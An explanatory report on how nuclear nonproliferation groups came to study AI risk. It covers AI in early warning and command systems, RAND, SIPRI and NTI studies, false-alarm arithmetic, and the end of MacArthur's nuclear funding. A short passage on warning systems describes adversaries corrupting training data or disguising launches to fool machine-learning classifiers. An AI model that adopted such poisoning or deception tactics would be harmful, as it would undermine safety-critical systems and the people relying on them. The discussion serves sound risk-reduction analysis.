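# How nuclear nonproliferation organizations took up AI risk

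## What nuclear nonproliferation organizations do and which AI risks concern them

Nuclear nonproliferation organizations are nongovernmental bodies whose founding purpose or main work is to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, reduce their number or make their use less likely. Scientists formed some of them, and others are research institutes, advocacy groups or charities that run their own projects. Since about 2015, many have added work on artificial intelligence (AI). They brought methods they had developed over decades of dealing with governments about nuclear weapons, and those methods suit some AI risks much better than others.

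### The organizations

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb, founded the earliest groups. They formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945 and renamed it the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1946, according to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Project scientists at the University of Chicago started a magazine in 1945, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). In 1947 it introduced the Doomsday Clock, which represents how close humanity is to catastrophe as the time left until midnight. The magazine's original task, as quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, was to help "formulate the opinion and responsibilities of scientists" and to educate the public about nuclear energy.

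Both circles wanted to talk to Soviet colleagues, which was impossible while Stalin lived. *The Early Days of Pugwash*, by the physicist Joseph Rotblat (2001), describes how 22 scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a benefactor from Ohio, paid for the meeting. The organizers thought it would probably break up in disagreement, but it grew into a standing series, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs.

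Andrew Carnegie gave $10 million in 1910 to found the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, hoping to hasten the end of war. According to the Endowment's *Our Story*, it took up nuclear risk as a long-term subject only in the 1970s. (The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which he set up in 1911, is a separate, grant-making foundation.) The Swedish Parliament decided in 1966 to establish the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which has about 100 people and still gets a substantial part of its income from the Swedish government. Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon founded the Stimson Center in Washington in 1989, as the Cold War was ending, and much of its early work dealt with arms control and weapons of mass destruction. All three institutes also study other subjects, but this report includes them because of their nuclear programs.

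The Arms Control Association publishes a monthly journal and lobbies. It began in 1971 as a project of the Carnegie Endowment and became independent the next year. According to its *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*, its founders included many former officials from the first rounds of arms control, and its second board chair, Gerard Smith, had been the chief American negotiator of the 1972 missile treaties with the Soviet Union. In 2020, after some US officials proposed resuming nuclear testing, the association led what it describes as a successful effort to get Congress to refuse funding for the tests.

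The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is the youngest of the group. Former senator Sam Nunn, media owner Ted Turner and former energy official Charles Curtis announced it in January 2001. NTI does research and convenes meetings, but it also starts practical projects that it hopes governments will take over. According to NTI's *The Legacy of Ted Turner*, it prompted a US program that has spent more than $3 billion on removing or eliminating over 200 bombs' worth of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries.

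Foundations pay for much of this work. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) lists $3.5 million in grants to NTI since 2008. The MacArthur Foundation, which has since left the nuclear field, gave the Arms Control Association a major grant in 2011.

### Four working tools

These organizations can bring rivals together, publish facts, place experienced people close to those in power, and train successors, but none can sign a treaty or inspect a reactor on its own authority. Most accounts of how well this work succeeds come from the organizations themselves or their funders, so claims of influence warrant some skepticism.

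Unofficial talks between experts from rival states are called Track 2 dialogue, or Track 1.5 when officials join in an informal capacity. Pugwash, which set the pattern for these talks, invites people to represent only themselves. It holds its smaller meetings in private so that participants can try out ideas without committing a government to them. The arrangement depends on both sides believing in it. In 1960 the leader of the Soviet group, Alexander Topchiev, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the request because he thought the congress was a propaganda exercise that would discredit Pugwash in the West, and Topchiev later thanked him privately.

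Stimson took the method to India and Pakistan in 1992. The Stimson Center's *Stimson's South Asia Programming to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* says it introduced "confidence-building measures" from the Cold War, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises and missile tests. Krepon, a Stimson founder, later claimed in an anniversary post, Arms Control Wonk's *Silver Anniversary Celebrations and Fireworks* (2014), that every such measure the two governments had adopted was "midwifed" in Stimson's workshops, Track 2 meetings and publications. He also listed proposals that failed because Indian and Pakistani leaders had other priorities, including an agreement on incidents at sea. His account suggests that the talks gave governments options but could not make them choose one.

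Public data is the least disputed of the four tools. Governments keep the size of their arsenals largely secret, so outside analysts estimate it through open-source intelligence, the study of public or commercial material such as satellite images, trade records and technical papers. FAS experts have compiled the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook*, a running account of the world's arsenals, since 1987. The Notebook has sometimes informed governments too. The news release *Can we track the world's nuclear weapons?* (2015) quotes its writers at the time as saying that Japan had learned from it about American nuclear weapons on Iwo Jima and Chichi Jima and a very large arsenal on Okinawa. SIPRI's yearbook carries similar figures. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the global total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 in military stockpiles.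 Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda also work on the Notebook, so the best-known numbers from FAS, the Bulletin and SIPRI depend on the work of a few people.

Former officials help these groups get a hearing in government, and people from the groups also take government jobs. Rose Gottemoeller directed the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow center from 2006 through 2008 and used it, in her words, as a "platform to plan the next stages of arms reduction." In 2008, as a board member of the Arms Control Association, she also published ideas for a new treaty. The next year President Obama made her an assistant secretary of state, and she became chief negotiator of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in early 2026. The Carnegie Corporation counts New START among the Endowment's greatest successes. That probably overstates the Endowment's role,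 which was to give a future negotiator two years to prepare in Moscow, because the treaty also depended on both governments wanting it.

Finally, these organizations train people. The Arms Control Association has hosted Scoville Peace Fellows, young scholars starting out in the field, since the program began in the mid-1980s. Stimson brought in more than 70 visiting fellows from India and Pakistan, including military officers, to study confidence-building measures. FAS announced a bootcamp for the summer of 2025, funded by the Carnegie Corporation, to teach newcomers its methods of open-source nuclear analysis.

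### Earlier additions: biology and climate

Nuclear organizations had taken up other subjects before AI. NTI, for example, worked on biological threats from its first year. Margaret Hamburg, a physician and former New York City health commissioner, ran the program from the start. In an interview with NTI (2021), she recalled that its founders were thinking mainly of nuclear weapons, but that Nunn knew of the Soviet Union's large biological weapons programs and feared that terrorists would one day be able to obtain and alter disease agents. Hamburg argued for covering natural outbreaks too, because detecting and responding to an epidemic requires much the same systems whether or not someone caused it. Early projects included a disease-surveillance network among Middle Eastern countries with a history of conflict, and a revolving fund that let the World Health Organization send investigators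 to an outbreak without first raising the money.

The program used the same kinds of people and contacts as the nuclear side. Elizabeth Cameron came to it from the White House biodefense staff, and said when she arrived that NTI's record on biology was less well known because of the word "nuclear" in its name. When she returned to the White House in 2021, Hamburg rejoined NTI to fill in for her.

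In January 2007 the Bulletin's board moved the Doomsday Clock from seven minutes to midnight to five and, for the first time, gave climate change as one of the reasons, calling its dangers "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in an essay for the Kroc Institute (2023) that in 1947 the Clock could measure both the risk of nuclear war and the risk that humanity would destroy itself with its own technology, because only nuclear weapons could do that. By 2007 other technologies could too, so the board had to choose between the two meanings, and it chose the broader one. The magazine had run a cover story on global warming as early as 1978.

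Bronson conceded that the decision remained among the most controversial the organization had taken. A nuclear exchange could end civilization in minutes, while climate change does its damage gradually over decades, and the Clock has to represent both. She defended the decision by saying that the Clock shows whether humanity is at greater risk than before, and that nobody could judge that from nuclear weapons alone anymore. The same reasoning would allow the Clock to reflect any dangerous technology that people create. NTI's approach was narrower and more expensive, since it meant hiring specialists in the new subject and giving them projects to run.

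### Three kinds of AI risk

In February 2026 FAS gathered more than 60 people from government, industry, research and philanthropy to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, partnered with FAS and paid for the work. Participants complained that debate becomes useless when people treat "AI" as a single thing or all risks from weapons of mass destruction as interchangeable. This report distinguishes three kinds of risk, which are AI in nuclear systems, AI-assisted weapons development, and risk from frontier AI itself. Nuclear expertise applies directly to the first, partly to the second, and only by analogy to the third.

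AI in nuclear systems means using AI to provide early warning, advise leaders, or command nuclear forces. Specialists use the term NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) for the people and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. The FAS participants sorted the possible uses of AI across the nuclear enterprise into eight groups. They saw less danger in weapons research and maintenance than in decision-making and the direction of forces, where an error could start a war.

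Early warning is one example. In 1995 the Russian military mistook a US-Norwegian scientific rocket for a nuclear missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to attack the United States, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. An AI system that combines data from many sensors might clear up such a mistake sooner. It might also raise a false alarm itself, and by speeding up each step it could remove the time available to telephone the other side. One panelist at the FAS meeting argued that the slowness of the existing process has helped to calm crises.

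AI could also upset strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Stability depends heavily on each side's confidence that enough of its forces would survive an attack to strike back. If AI analysis of surveillance data began to find missiles that had been safely hidden, their owner would have a motive to fire them before losing them. Nuclear specialists have studied launch procedures, false alarms and crisis behavior for decades, which prepares them to assess this risk. But the FAS participants found that AI developers know little about nuclear operations, and that policymakers know too little about current models to write precise rules.

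AI-assisted weapons development is the use of AI to help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The clearest example so far is biological. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but researchers showed that generative AI could redesign harmful proteins into "paraphrased" variants with different sequences that the screening software missed. After a joint effort to patch it, the software caught 72% of the variants on average and 97% of those most likely to still work, according to NTI (2026).

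Nuclear experience only partly helps with this kind of risk. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in a paper for the FAS meeting that physicists knew even before the first test that no single "secret" could keep the bomb from spreading. Controls have instead concentrated on material, because only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for a weapon's core. Someone who learned bomb design from an AI model would still need to obtain one of them. Biological materials are far easier to get than nuclear ones, as Cameron pointed out at NTI. But experience in judging research that has both peaceful and harmful uses does carry over. NTI paid for a National Academies study in 2004 that named seven categories of experiment that should be reviewed before they begin, and its later biosecurity initiative led to a shared tool for screening DNA orders. NTI's current AI programs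 grew partly out of that work.

Risk from frontier AI itself is the risk of harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Panda considers a possible AI system far more intelligent than people in every field, and a proposed treaty that would cap compute, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run AI. The model for such a cap is nuclear safeguards. These are the accounting, inspection and analysis that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards are one form of verification, which means checking that a party keeps to an agreed rule.

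Panda doubts that the model fits AI. The IAEA can use physics to say roughly how much uranium or plutonium is "significant," but nobody can set an equivalent amount of compute, because a system's danger also depends on its data, training methods and design. States have always had a monopoly on the nuclear material in weapons programs, while private firms make and own most of what matters in AI. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, countries gave up the bomb and accepted inspection in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Panda thinks a comparable bargain over AI will be hard to find. The danger may also be harder to recognize, because the world learned of the atomic bomb when it was used on Hiroshima, but a laboratory could make a comparable breakthrough in AI without outsiders immediately knowing.

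He finds the nuclear age's lessons about people and institutions more useful. The United States checks the reliability of people who handle its nuclear weapons, and he would extend such vetting to people who run powerful AI in sensitive settings. He thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis was dangerous less because of the bomb itself than because of misperception, poor communication and bad incentives, all of which can arise in an AI company rushing to release a system.

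## The first studies of AI and nuclear stability, 2015 to 2021

In 2015 the Carnegie Corporation of New York invited research teams to study how new technologies might raise the risk of nuclear war. Inside Philanthropy's *Can Nukes Get Any Scarier?* noted at the time that few other foundations still took an interest in nuclear weapons. Nearly 50 teams applied. In October the foundation picked six and offered each up to $500,000 over two years, about $3 million in all.

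Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Six Nuclear Security Programs Win Major Grants* (2015) lists the winning projects, none of which has AI in its title. The RAND Corporation proposed to study hypersonic missiles; King's College London, missile defense; and the Georgia Institute of Technology, escalation in cyber conflict. The Carnegie Endowment planned to study "entanglement," the danger that new non-nuclear technology could turn a conventional war nuclear. Georgetown University and a joint team from Harvard and the Center for a New American Security each planned broader work on "disruptive technologies." Carnegie Corporation's companion article, *New Technologies and the Nuclear Threat* (2015), mentioned AI, but only as something that might drive autonomous weapons "on a longer time horizon."

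The grants influenced later work on AI mainly through their research question, which was whether a new technology would weaken nuclear deterrence. The Carnegie Corporation also wanted teams that combined technical and policy knowledge, used unclassified sources and involved policymakers from the start, and the first AI studies were largely done this way. It funded only some of them, including SIPRI's two-year project. RAND paid for its AI workshops with donors' gifts and its own operating income. Ten years after the grants, the foundation ran a similar competition and this time named AI among the subjects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025).

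### RAND, SIPRI and NTI

RAND, an American research organization known for its defense work, is not a nonproliferation organization, but SIPRI and NTI both drew on its report. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) describes three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 about the world of 2040. At the first, 16 people sketched future confrontations, on the theory that world politics is easier to predict than AI. In one sketch, the New START treaty collapsed and Russia pulled ahead in long-range weapons. The second, in San Francisco, had 19 participants, including AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories. At the third, RAND presented the results to 15 people, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau.

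Participants agreed that AI could badly damage strategic stability by 2040, but disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn sorted their views into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI would be able to do some of them and should have no part in nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" cared most about how easily an enemy could trick an AI system, which might strengthen or weaken stability.

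SIPRI wanted to know whether the answer differed by region. It held workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and one in New York for all the regions together, then published three volumes of essays by the participants. The first, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), collected the views of 14 experts from Europe and North America, and volumes on East Asia and South Asia followed. For the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) also searched public sources for what eight nuclear-armed states were doing with AI, leaving out Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons. They found little evidence. For North Korea it came largely from university journals, and official sources elsewhere gave few details about AI in nuclear forces.

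All eight governments had made AI a priority, but the SIPRI team expected it to enter nuclear forces slowly. In 2016 the American military was still using eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate its nuclear operations. The team also doubted that AI would set off a nuclear war without political tension and poor communication, and it thought that a weaker country's use of AI might even restore a lost balance.

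In an NTI desk study, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller (2021) rated the benefit, risk and effect on stability of each use of AI that seemed possible within ten years. They rated protecting communication links as the safest and most useful, and automated retaliation, in which a machine launches weapons after an attack, as the most dangerous. Early warning and advice to leaders fell in between. They wanted a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons and recommended that nuclear-armed states declare that humans will always authorize nuclear use.

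Most of the lead authors were weapons specialists who had taken up AI. Edward Geist was a historian of Russia who had held two nuclear security fellowships. His coauthor Andrew Lohn was the exception. He was an engineer who had used AI to route drones and identify whale calls, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). At SIPRI, Vincent Boulanin had studied autonomy in conventional weapons, and Lora Saalman had written about Chinese and Russian hypersonic missiles. Jill Hruby, a mechanical engineer, had spent 34 years at Sandia National Laboratories, whose work includes nuclear weapons, and directed it from 2015 to 2017. M. Nina Miller had interned at NTI.

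The Senate confirmed Hruby in July 2021 as head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, and NTI published the paper the next month. She was more likely chosen for her long career at Sandia than for her work on AI, but she came to the job having just spent part of two years thinking about how AI might affect those warheads.

### Finding hidden missiles

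RAND's participants worried most that AI could help an enemy find missiles on mobile launchers. Russia and China rely heavily on these launchers, which move by road or rail, because an enemy has to find them to destroy them in a first strike. AI could make them easier to find by picking them out of images and combining data from many sensors.

Geist and Lohn used an unpublished RAND model to estimate what an attacker would need to destroy a mobile launcher after finding it. Even with the launcher's exact position, the attacker has to allow for its moving while the weapon is in flight. In open country, doubling the flight time quadruples the area the launcher could reach. With a ten-minute flight from a submarine, destroying one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it, and with a flight time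 of a few minutes even conventional weapons might be enough. An attacker would therefore need weapons close to the target as well as good software. Geist and Lohn saw an opportunity for arms control, since states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away and check that they had done so.

The owner of the launchers cannot tell how good the other side's software is, but may act on its fears anyway. The SIPRI team wrote that a frightened government might build more nuclear weapons, drop a promise not to use them first, put its forces on higher alert, or automate retaliation. Geist and Lohn thought a system that almost worked might be more dangerous than one that already did. They cited Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russian television revealed in 2015, as an example of what a country can build when it fears for its deterrent. The Russian press reported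 that the drone had AI. Hruby and Miller later found it unclear whether it could steer around obstacles by itself, and judged that it was probably only semi-autonomous, with the place of detonation chosen before launch.

Participants at RAND's San Francisco workshop disagreed about whether the tracking would work. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought it would. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI systems that generate fake images, thought the launchers' owner could always fool the software. The disagreement was about a technical question in machine learning that nuclear experience could not settle. An owner that believes it can fool the software has less reason to panic, but a country that believes it can fool the other side's warning system could be tempted to attack.

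### Warning, time and trust

Hruby and Miller estimated that a leader facing a long-range missile attack has about 15 minutes to decide what to do. In the American system, satellites first detect the heat of a launch. Analysts in Colorado then check the report against ground radar, work out where the missile is heading and pass the warning up. AI could combine the data faster and leave more of the 15 minutes for the decision. Hruby and Miller thought this would probably help stability if states used it with existing sensors and managed the risks.

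The SIPRI team pointed out, however, that if every military uses AI to act faster, the conflict speeds up and commanders end up with less time than before. They then need more automation to keep pace. Whether AI lengthens or shortens the time to decide therefore depends on what the opponent does with it, so studying one country's warning system is not enough to tell.

Warning data can also be wrong. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet strike because a training simulation had got into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused a similar false warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five and told his superiors it was a false alarm.

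Machine learning gives warning systems new ways to fail. Nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange, so designers must train warning software partly on simulated attacks, and it may fail badly in situations the simulations left out. An enemy could also corrupt the training data, or disguise a launch so that the software classes it as harmless. Geist and Lohn pointed out that disguising a launch does not require access to the system. Hruby and Miller added that a third party might feed in false signs of an attack.

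Even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose it examines 1,000 harmless signals a year, such as test launches and faulty readings, and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. Suppose also that a real attack comes once a century and the system has a 99% chance of detecting it. Over a century, it will examine 100,000 harmless signals and raise about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.99 correct ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is 0.99 divided by 100.99, or about 1%. The table compares this with two possible improvements, using illustrative figures rather than estimates for any actual system.

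| Warning arrangement | False alarms per century | Real attacks caught per century, on average | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, wrong on 1 in 1,000 harmless signals | 100 | 0.99 | about 1% |
| One better system, wrong on 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.99 | about 9% |
| Two independent systems that must agree, each wrong on 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.98 | about 91% |

A second, independent check helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first system. One Russian expert made a similar point at a SIPRI workshop, saying that false alarms like Petrov's "happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert would not launch on a warning from one system. Others replied that a poor or frightened state might not be so careful, and several named North Korea.

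The benefit also disappears if the two systems make the same mistakes, as they might if both had learned from the same simulations. Checking takes time, too. Hruby and Miller described a system that, if it had already detected launch preparations, would alert leaders based on satellite data alone, before other sensors confirmed the attack. Leaders would gain minutes, but until that confirmation came, only one kind of sensor would support the alarm.

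People remain the last safeguard, but researchers doubted how well they would perform. One concern was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The better system in the table gives a false alarm only once in ten years, so its operators would have little practice in doubting it, even though about ten in eleven of its alarms would be false. Hruby and Miller cited research suggesting that people distrust automated advice at first and later follow it even against their own expert judgment. The SIPRI team also gave an example of the opposite error, relying too little on an automated system: the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

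Geist and Lohn expected the same problem with AI that advises leaders in a crisis. Some participants could not imagine a president listening to a computer about nuclear war, while others could, and the difference seemed to be age. All this weakens the field's most popular recommendation, that a human should make the final decision. Hruby and Miller supported that rule but conceded that people would not catch every error.

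### What the studies left out

These studies barely cover risk from frontier AI itself. Geist and Lohn considered superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but set it aside on the grounds that it would either save or destroy humanity, and nuclear policy would matter little in either case. The SIPRI team wrote that even optimistic researchers expected AI with general human abilities to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. Hruby and Miller put it "a decade or two away" and looked only ten years ahead. None of the three studies took up AI-assisted weapons development as a subject. The Carnegie Corporation had said in 2015 that it was also interested in technologies that make nuclear weapons easier to acquire, but it did not concentrate on them in that round.

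Some of the AI researchers at RAND's workshops suggested that a control regime for AI might be possible because only a few factories make advanced chips. Many other participants were skeptical, and at the last workshop most thought arms control for AI was impossible or would require extreme measures such as interning AI researchers. The treaty to cap compute that Ankit Panda later assessed relies on much the same idea about chips.

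The assumption that proved most wrong was that AI would stay narrow, with each system built for one task. General-purpose language models disproved it within a few years. RAND had thought it reasonable to expect an AI adviser by 2040, and these models made one possible sooner. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) urges the US Department of War to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, but opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions.

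On nuclear matters the early studies have held up better. New START did lapse, but it expired rather than collapsing as RAND had imagined. The State Department's arms control bureau, which had sent people to RAND's third workshop, later commissioned its own study of AI and nuclear risk, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023). Later assessments such as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) still weigh the benefits of machine learning against its risks and call for meaningful human control. SIPRI has continued to study the subject, and NTI has since started FutureSafe, a program on AI and other new technologies. It is harder to say whether AI has entered nuclear forces as slowly as the SIPRI team expected, because governments disclose so little about it.

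## The loss of nuclear philanthropy, 2018 to 2023

In February 2021, six months before NTI published its study of AI and nuclear weapons, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation told its grantees that it would stop funding nuclear work, which it had supported for about 40 years. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation spent $460 million over three decades and another $100 million from 2015 to 2020.

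Other foundations had already left the field. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation began a nuclear program in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). The Carnegie Corporation stayed but planned only about $8 million in nuclear grants for 2020, according to Longley's *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* (2020).

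### The bet on nuclear material

When Julia Stasch took over MacArthur in 2014, it had 18 programs. She closed many of them and put the money into a few "Big Bets," each meant to achieve a large change within a limited time. The board approved one on nuclear weapons in December 2015. Its goal was to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed to make a nuclear bomb, and to eliminate the world's stockpiles. MacArthur wanted the system of nuclear treaties and norms to be more stable by 2025, and it wanted governments to negotiate an agreement on the materials by 2030.

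This looked less far-fetched in 2015 than it does now, because many countries had given up some or all of their material during the Obama administration. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, MacArthur shifted money toward protecting existing treaties. It also dropped grants on security between India and Pakistan, the subject of Stimson's workshops since 1992. But its evaluator, ORS Impact, noted in the *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) that MacArthur had kept the same methods and expected results.

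By June 2020 the program had made 228 grants to 88 organizations, worth $100.8 million. ORS Impact, a consulting firm in Seattle, credited the recipients with contributing to several policy decisions, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and US funding for research on whether Navy submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for bombs. The recipients had also kept unofficial talks going while relations between governments worsened. Over the same years, however, the United States had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and from a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. ORS Impact judged the treaty system considerably weaker than in 2015 and found no "clear line of sight" to either the 2025 or the 2030 goal.

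MacArthur later repeated that phrase often, usually without the qualifications. ORS Impact had said that the 2025 goal might become achievable again if world politics improved and MacArthur changed its strategy. ORS Impact could not tell whether the slow progress came from a hostile environment, poor data or gaps in the strategy. It also suggested further work, for example on the risks of new types of reactor. MacArthur warned that using the findings to judge the wider nuclear field would be a misuse.

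### Why MacArthur left

The official reason was that neither the foundation's grants nor the state of the world offered a path to the goal. Valerie Chang, who headed the nuclear program, gave this reason in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* and, with two colleagues, in Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*. It is a good reason to end the bet on nuclear material but a weaker one for leaving the field. In Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the association's director called it "puzzling" that the board had not chosen a more achievable nuclear goal. The program also ended earlier than planned, as MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) acknowledges.

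The other explanation is that the foundation's leaders had changed. John Palfrey replaced Stasch in 2019. Emma Belcher, who had run the nuclear program for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to lead the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller foundation devoted to nuclear weapons. By that October Chang was interim director, so the program had no permanent head when its decisive review began.

Michael Krepon of Stimson blamed MacArthur's new leadership. He wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that MacArthur had grown tired of the subject, set a test that the field could not pass, and then turned to causes such as homelessness. Palfrey's own account partly supports him. In Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, Palfrey said that a foundation has to end programs if it is to "change with the times" and support a more diverse set of groups.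 *Why nuclear arms control is dead*, an opinion article in The Hill, speculated that MacArthur might have lost faith in cautious, step-by-step arms control.

The two main explanations are compatible. The evaluation gave the board a reason to end one strategy, and the change of leadership probably made the board less likely to adopt another. The evidence for the effect of the leadership change is circumstantial, since it rests on the timing of departures and the views of people who had lost a funder.

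MacArthur left gradually, spending about $30 million more on what it called a capstone. Its evaluators reviewed $25.7 million of that, in four categories, none of which was about AI. Half of the reviewed money, $12.8 million, was flexible support for ten established organizations. Another $5.5 million went to bringing new people into the field, $4.3 million to research challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence, and $3.1 million to work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power to slow climate change.

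The MacArthur Foundation included the Bulletin, the Carnegie Endowment, NTI and Stimson in its first round of flexible grants. The last round, announced in August 2022, added the Arms Control Association, according to MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* (2022). FAS and the European Leadership Network, a group of senior figures from across Europe, received money to diversify the field. MacArthur closed the program in 2024, when the last projects ended.

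### How much money the field lost

The most widely quoted estimate is that MacArthur supplied 45% of philanthropic money for nuclear work. Alexandra Toma, who directed the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations, put the total at about $47 million a year. Together the two figures imply a loss of about $21 million a year (0.45 × $47 million). *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) drew on grant data from 2014 to 2020. A fund run by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, helped pay for the report.

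The 45% share should not be applied to Toma's total, because ORS Impact applied it to a field of $81 million, according to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* (Kit, 2022). That would make MacArthur's part $36 million, about twice what the foundation says it spent in a typical year. Toma put MacArthur's average at $15 million, about a third of her total. Dividing the $100.8 million in grants by the five years and nine months in which MacArthur made them gives nearly $18 million a year. A loss of $15 million to $20 million a year is therefore better supported than $21 million, though the difference is small.

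The size of the whole field is much less certain. Most estimates come from one database, the Peace and Security Funding Map, which Toma's association runs with Candid, a nonprofit that collects grant records. The table compares figures drawn from it at different times. The earlier figure for 2017 comes from Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group (2019), and those for 2018 come from Longley and Kit. The later ones come from a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*.

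| Year | Earlier figure, in millions | Later figure, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | $45.9 |
| 2017 | $48.1 | $72.9 |
| 2018 | $37 and $51.9 | $83.7 |
| 2019 | – | $49.8 |
| 2020 | – | $33.5 |
| 2021 | – | $27.2 |

The database has given three totals for 2018, and the highest is more than double the lowest. The earlier figures cast doubt on the later ones, which show funding falling by two-thirds from 2018 to 2021, mostly before MacArthur announced anything. Foundations report some grants late, which raises the totals for past years and makes the newest year look too low. The total also depends on whether government agencies count as funders. A single large grant can create a peak in a field this small.

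Later estimates are rougher. Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, wrote that MacArthur's departure had cut the field's annual funding from $50 million to $30 million. That $20 million loss is consistent with the upper end of the range.

### The organizations that lost grants

Some groups lost a large part of their budgets. The Arms Control Association had 11.5 full-time staff and a budget of $1.6 million, a quarter of which ($400,000) came from MacArthur. Tierney (2021), in *'A big blow'*, told supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and education group in Washington, that it would lose $335,000 a year from a budget of about $1.2 million.

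The type of funding mattered as well as the amount. The Arms Control Association's grant was general support, which an organization may spend as it chooses. General support can cover rent, a salary between projects, or work on a subject that no funder has asked about. A group that loses it has to rely more on project grants, which pay for specified work, so its choice of subjects depends more on what the remaining donors prefer.

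The capstone postponed much of the damage. MacArthur's evaluators reported that nearly half of the ten established organizations had found some replacement money by 2024, but most of the ten still doubted they could carry on as before. A couple described their organization or the field as in crisis, and a couple were confident. Chang and colleagues reported that one grantee had used its MacArthur award to obtain matching money from an individual donor. Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin told Inside Philanthropy that the withdrawal was "proving disruptive." Tierney, who had written to his supporters with "considerable urgency" in 2021, now called his organization very stable.

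People in the field had predicted closures. The evaluators' summary reports people leaving but does not name any organization that closed. Toma mentioned one merger, between the campaign groups Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb in 2022, but did not blame it on the MacArthur Foundation. That year the foundation gave Global Zero $700,000 in general support and expected it to develop a new way of operating.

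### Longview and the collapse of FTX

The donors who showed most interest in replacing MacArthur came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. Many of its members prioritize risks that could end civilization, including advanced AI and engineered pandemics. Longview Philanthropy, which advises such donors, started a nuclear program in December 2021. Longview recruited Carl Robichaud, who had managed the Carnegie Corporation's nuclear grants until August 2021, to run it.

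Longview expected to give up to $10 million at first. It committed $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security research group in Washington, mainly for policies to keep a conflict from escalating into nuclear war. Longview valued the group's focus on the most extreme case, a war involving the United States, Russia or China, whereas MacArthur's program had focused on the material for bombs. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* recorded $500,000 over two years for Robichaud's work. Open Philanthropy was a much larger funder that also supported work on AI and pandemics.

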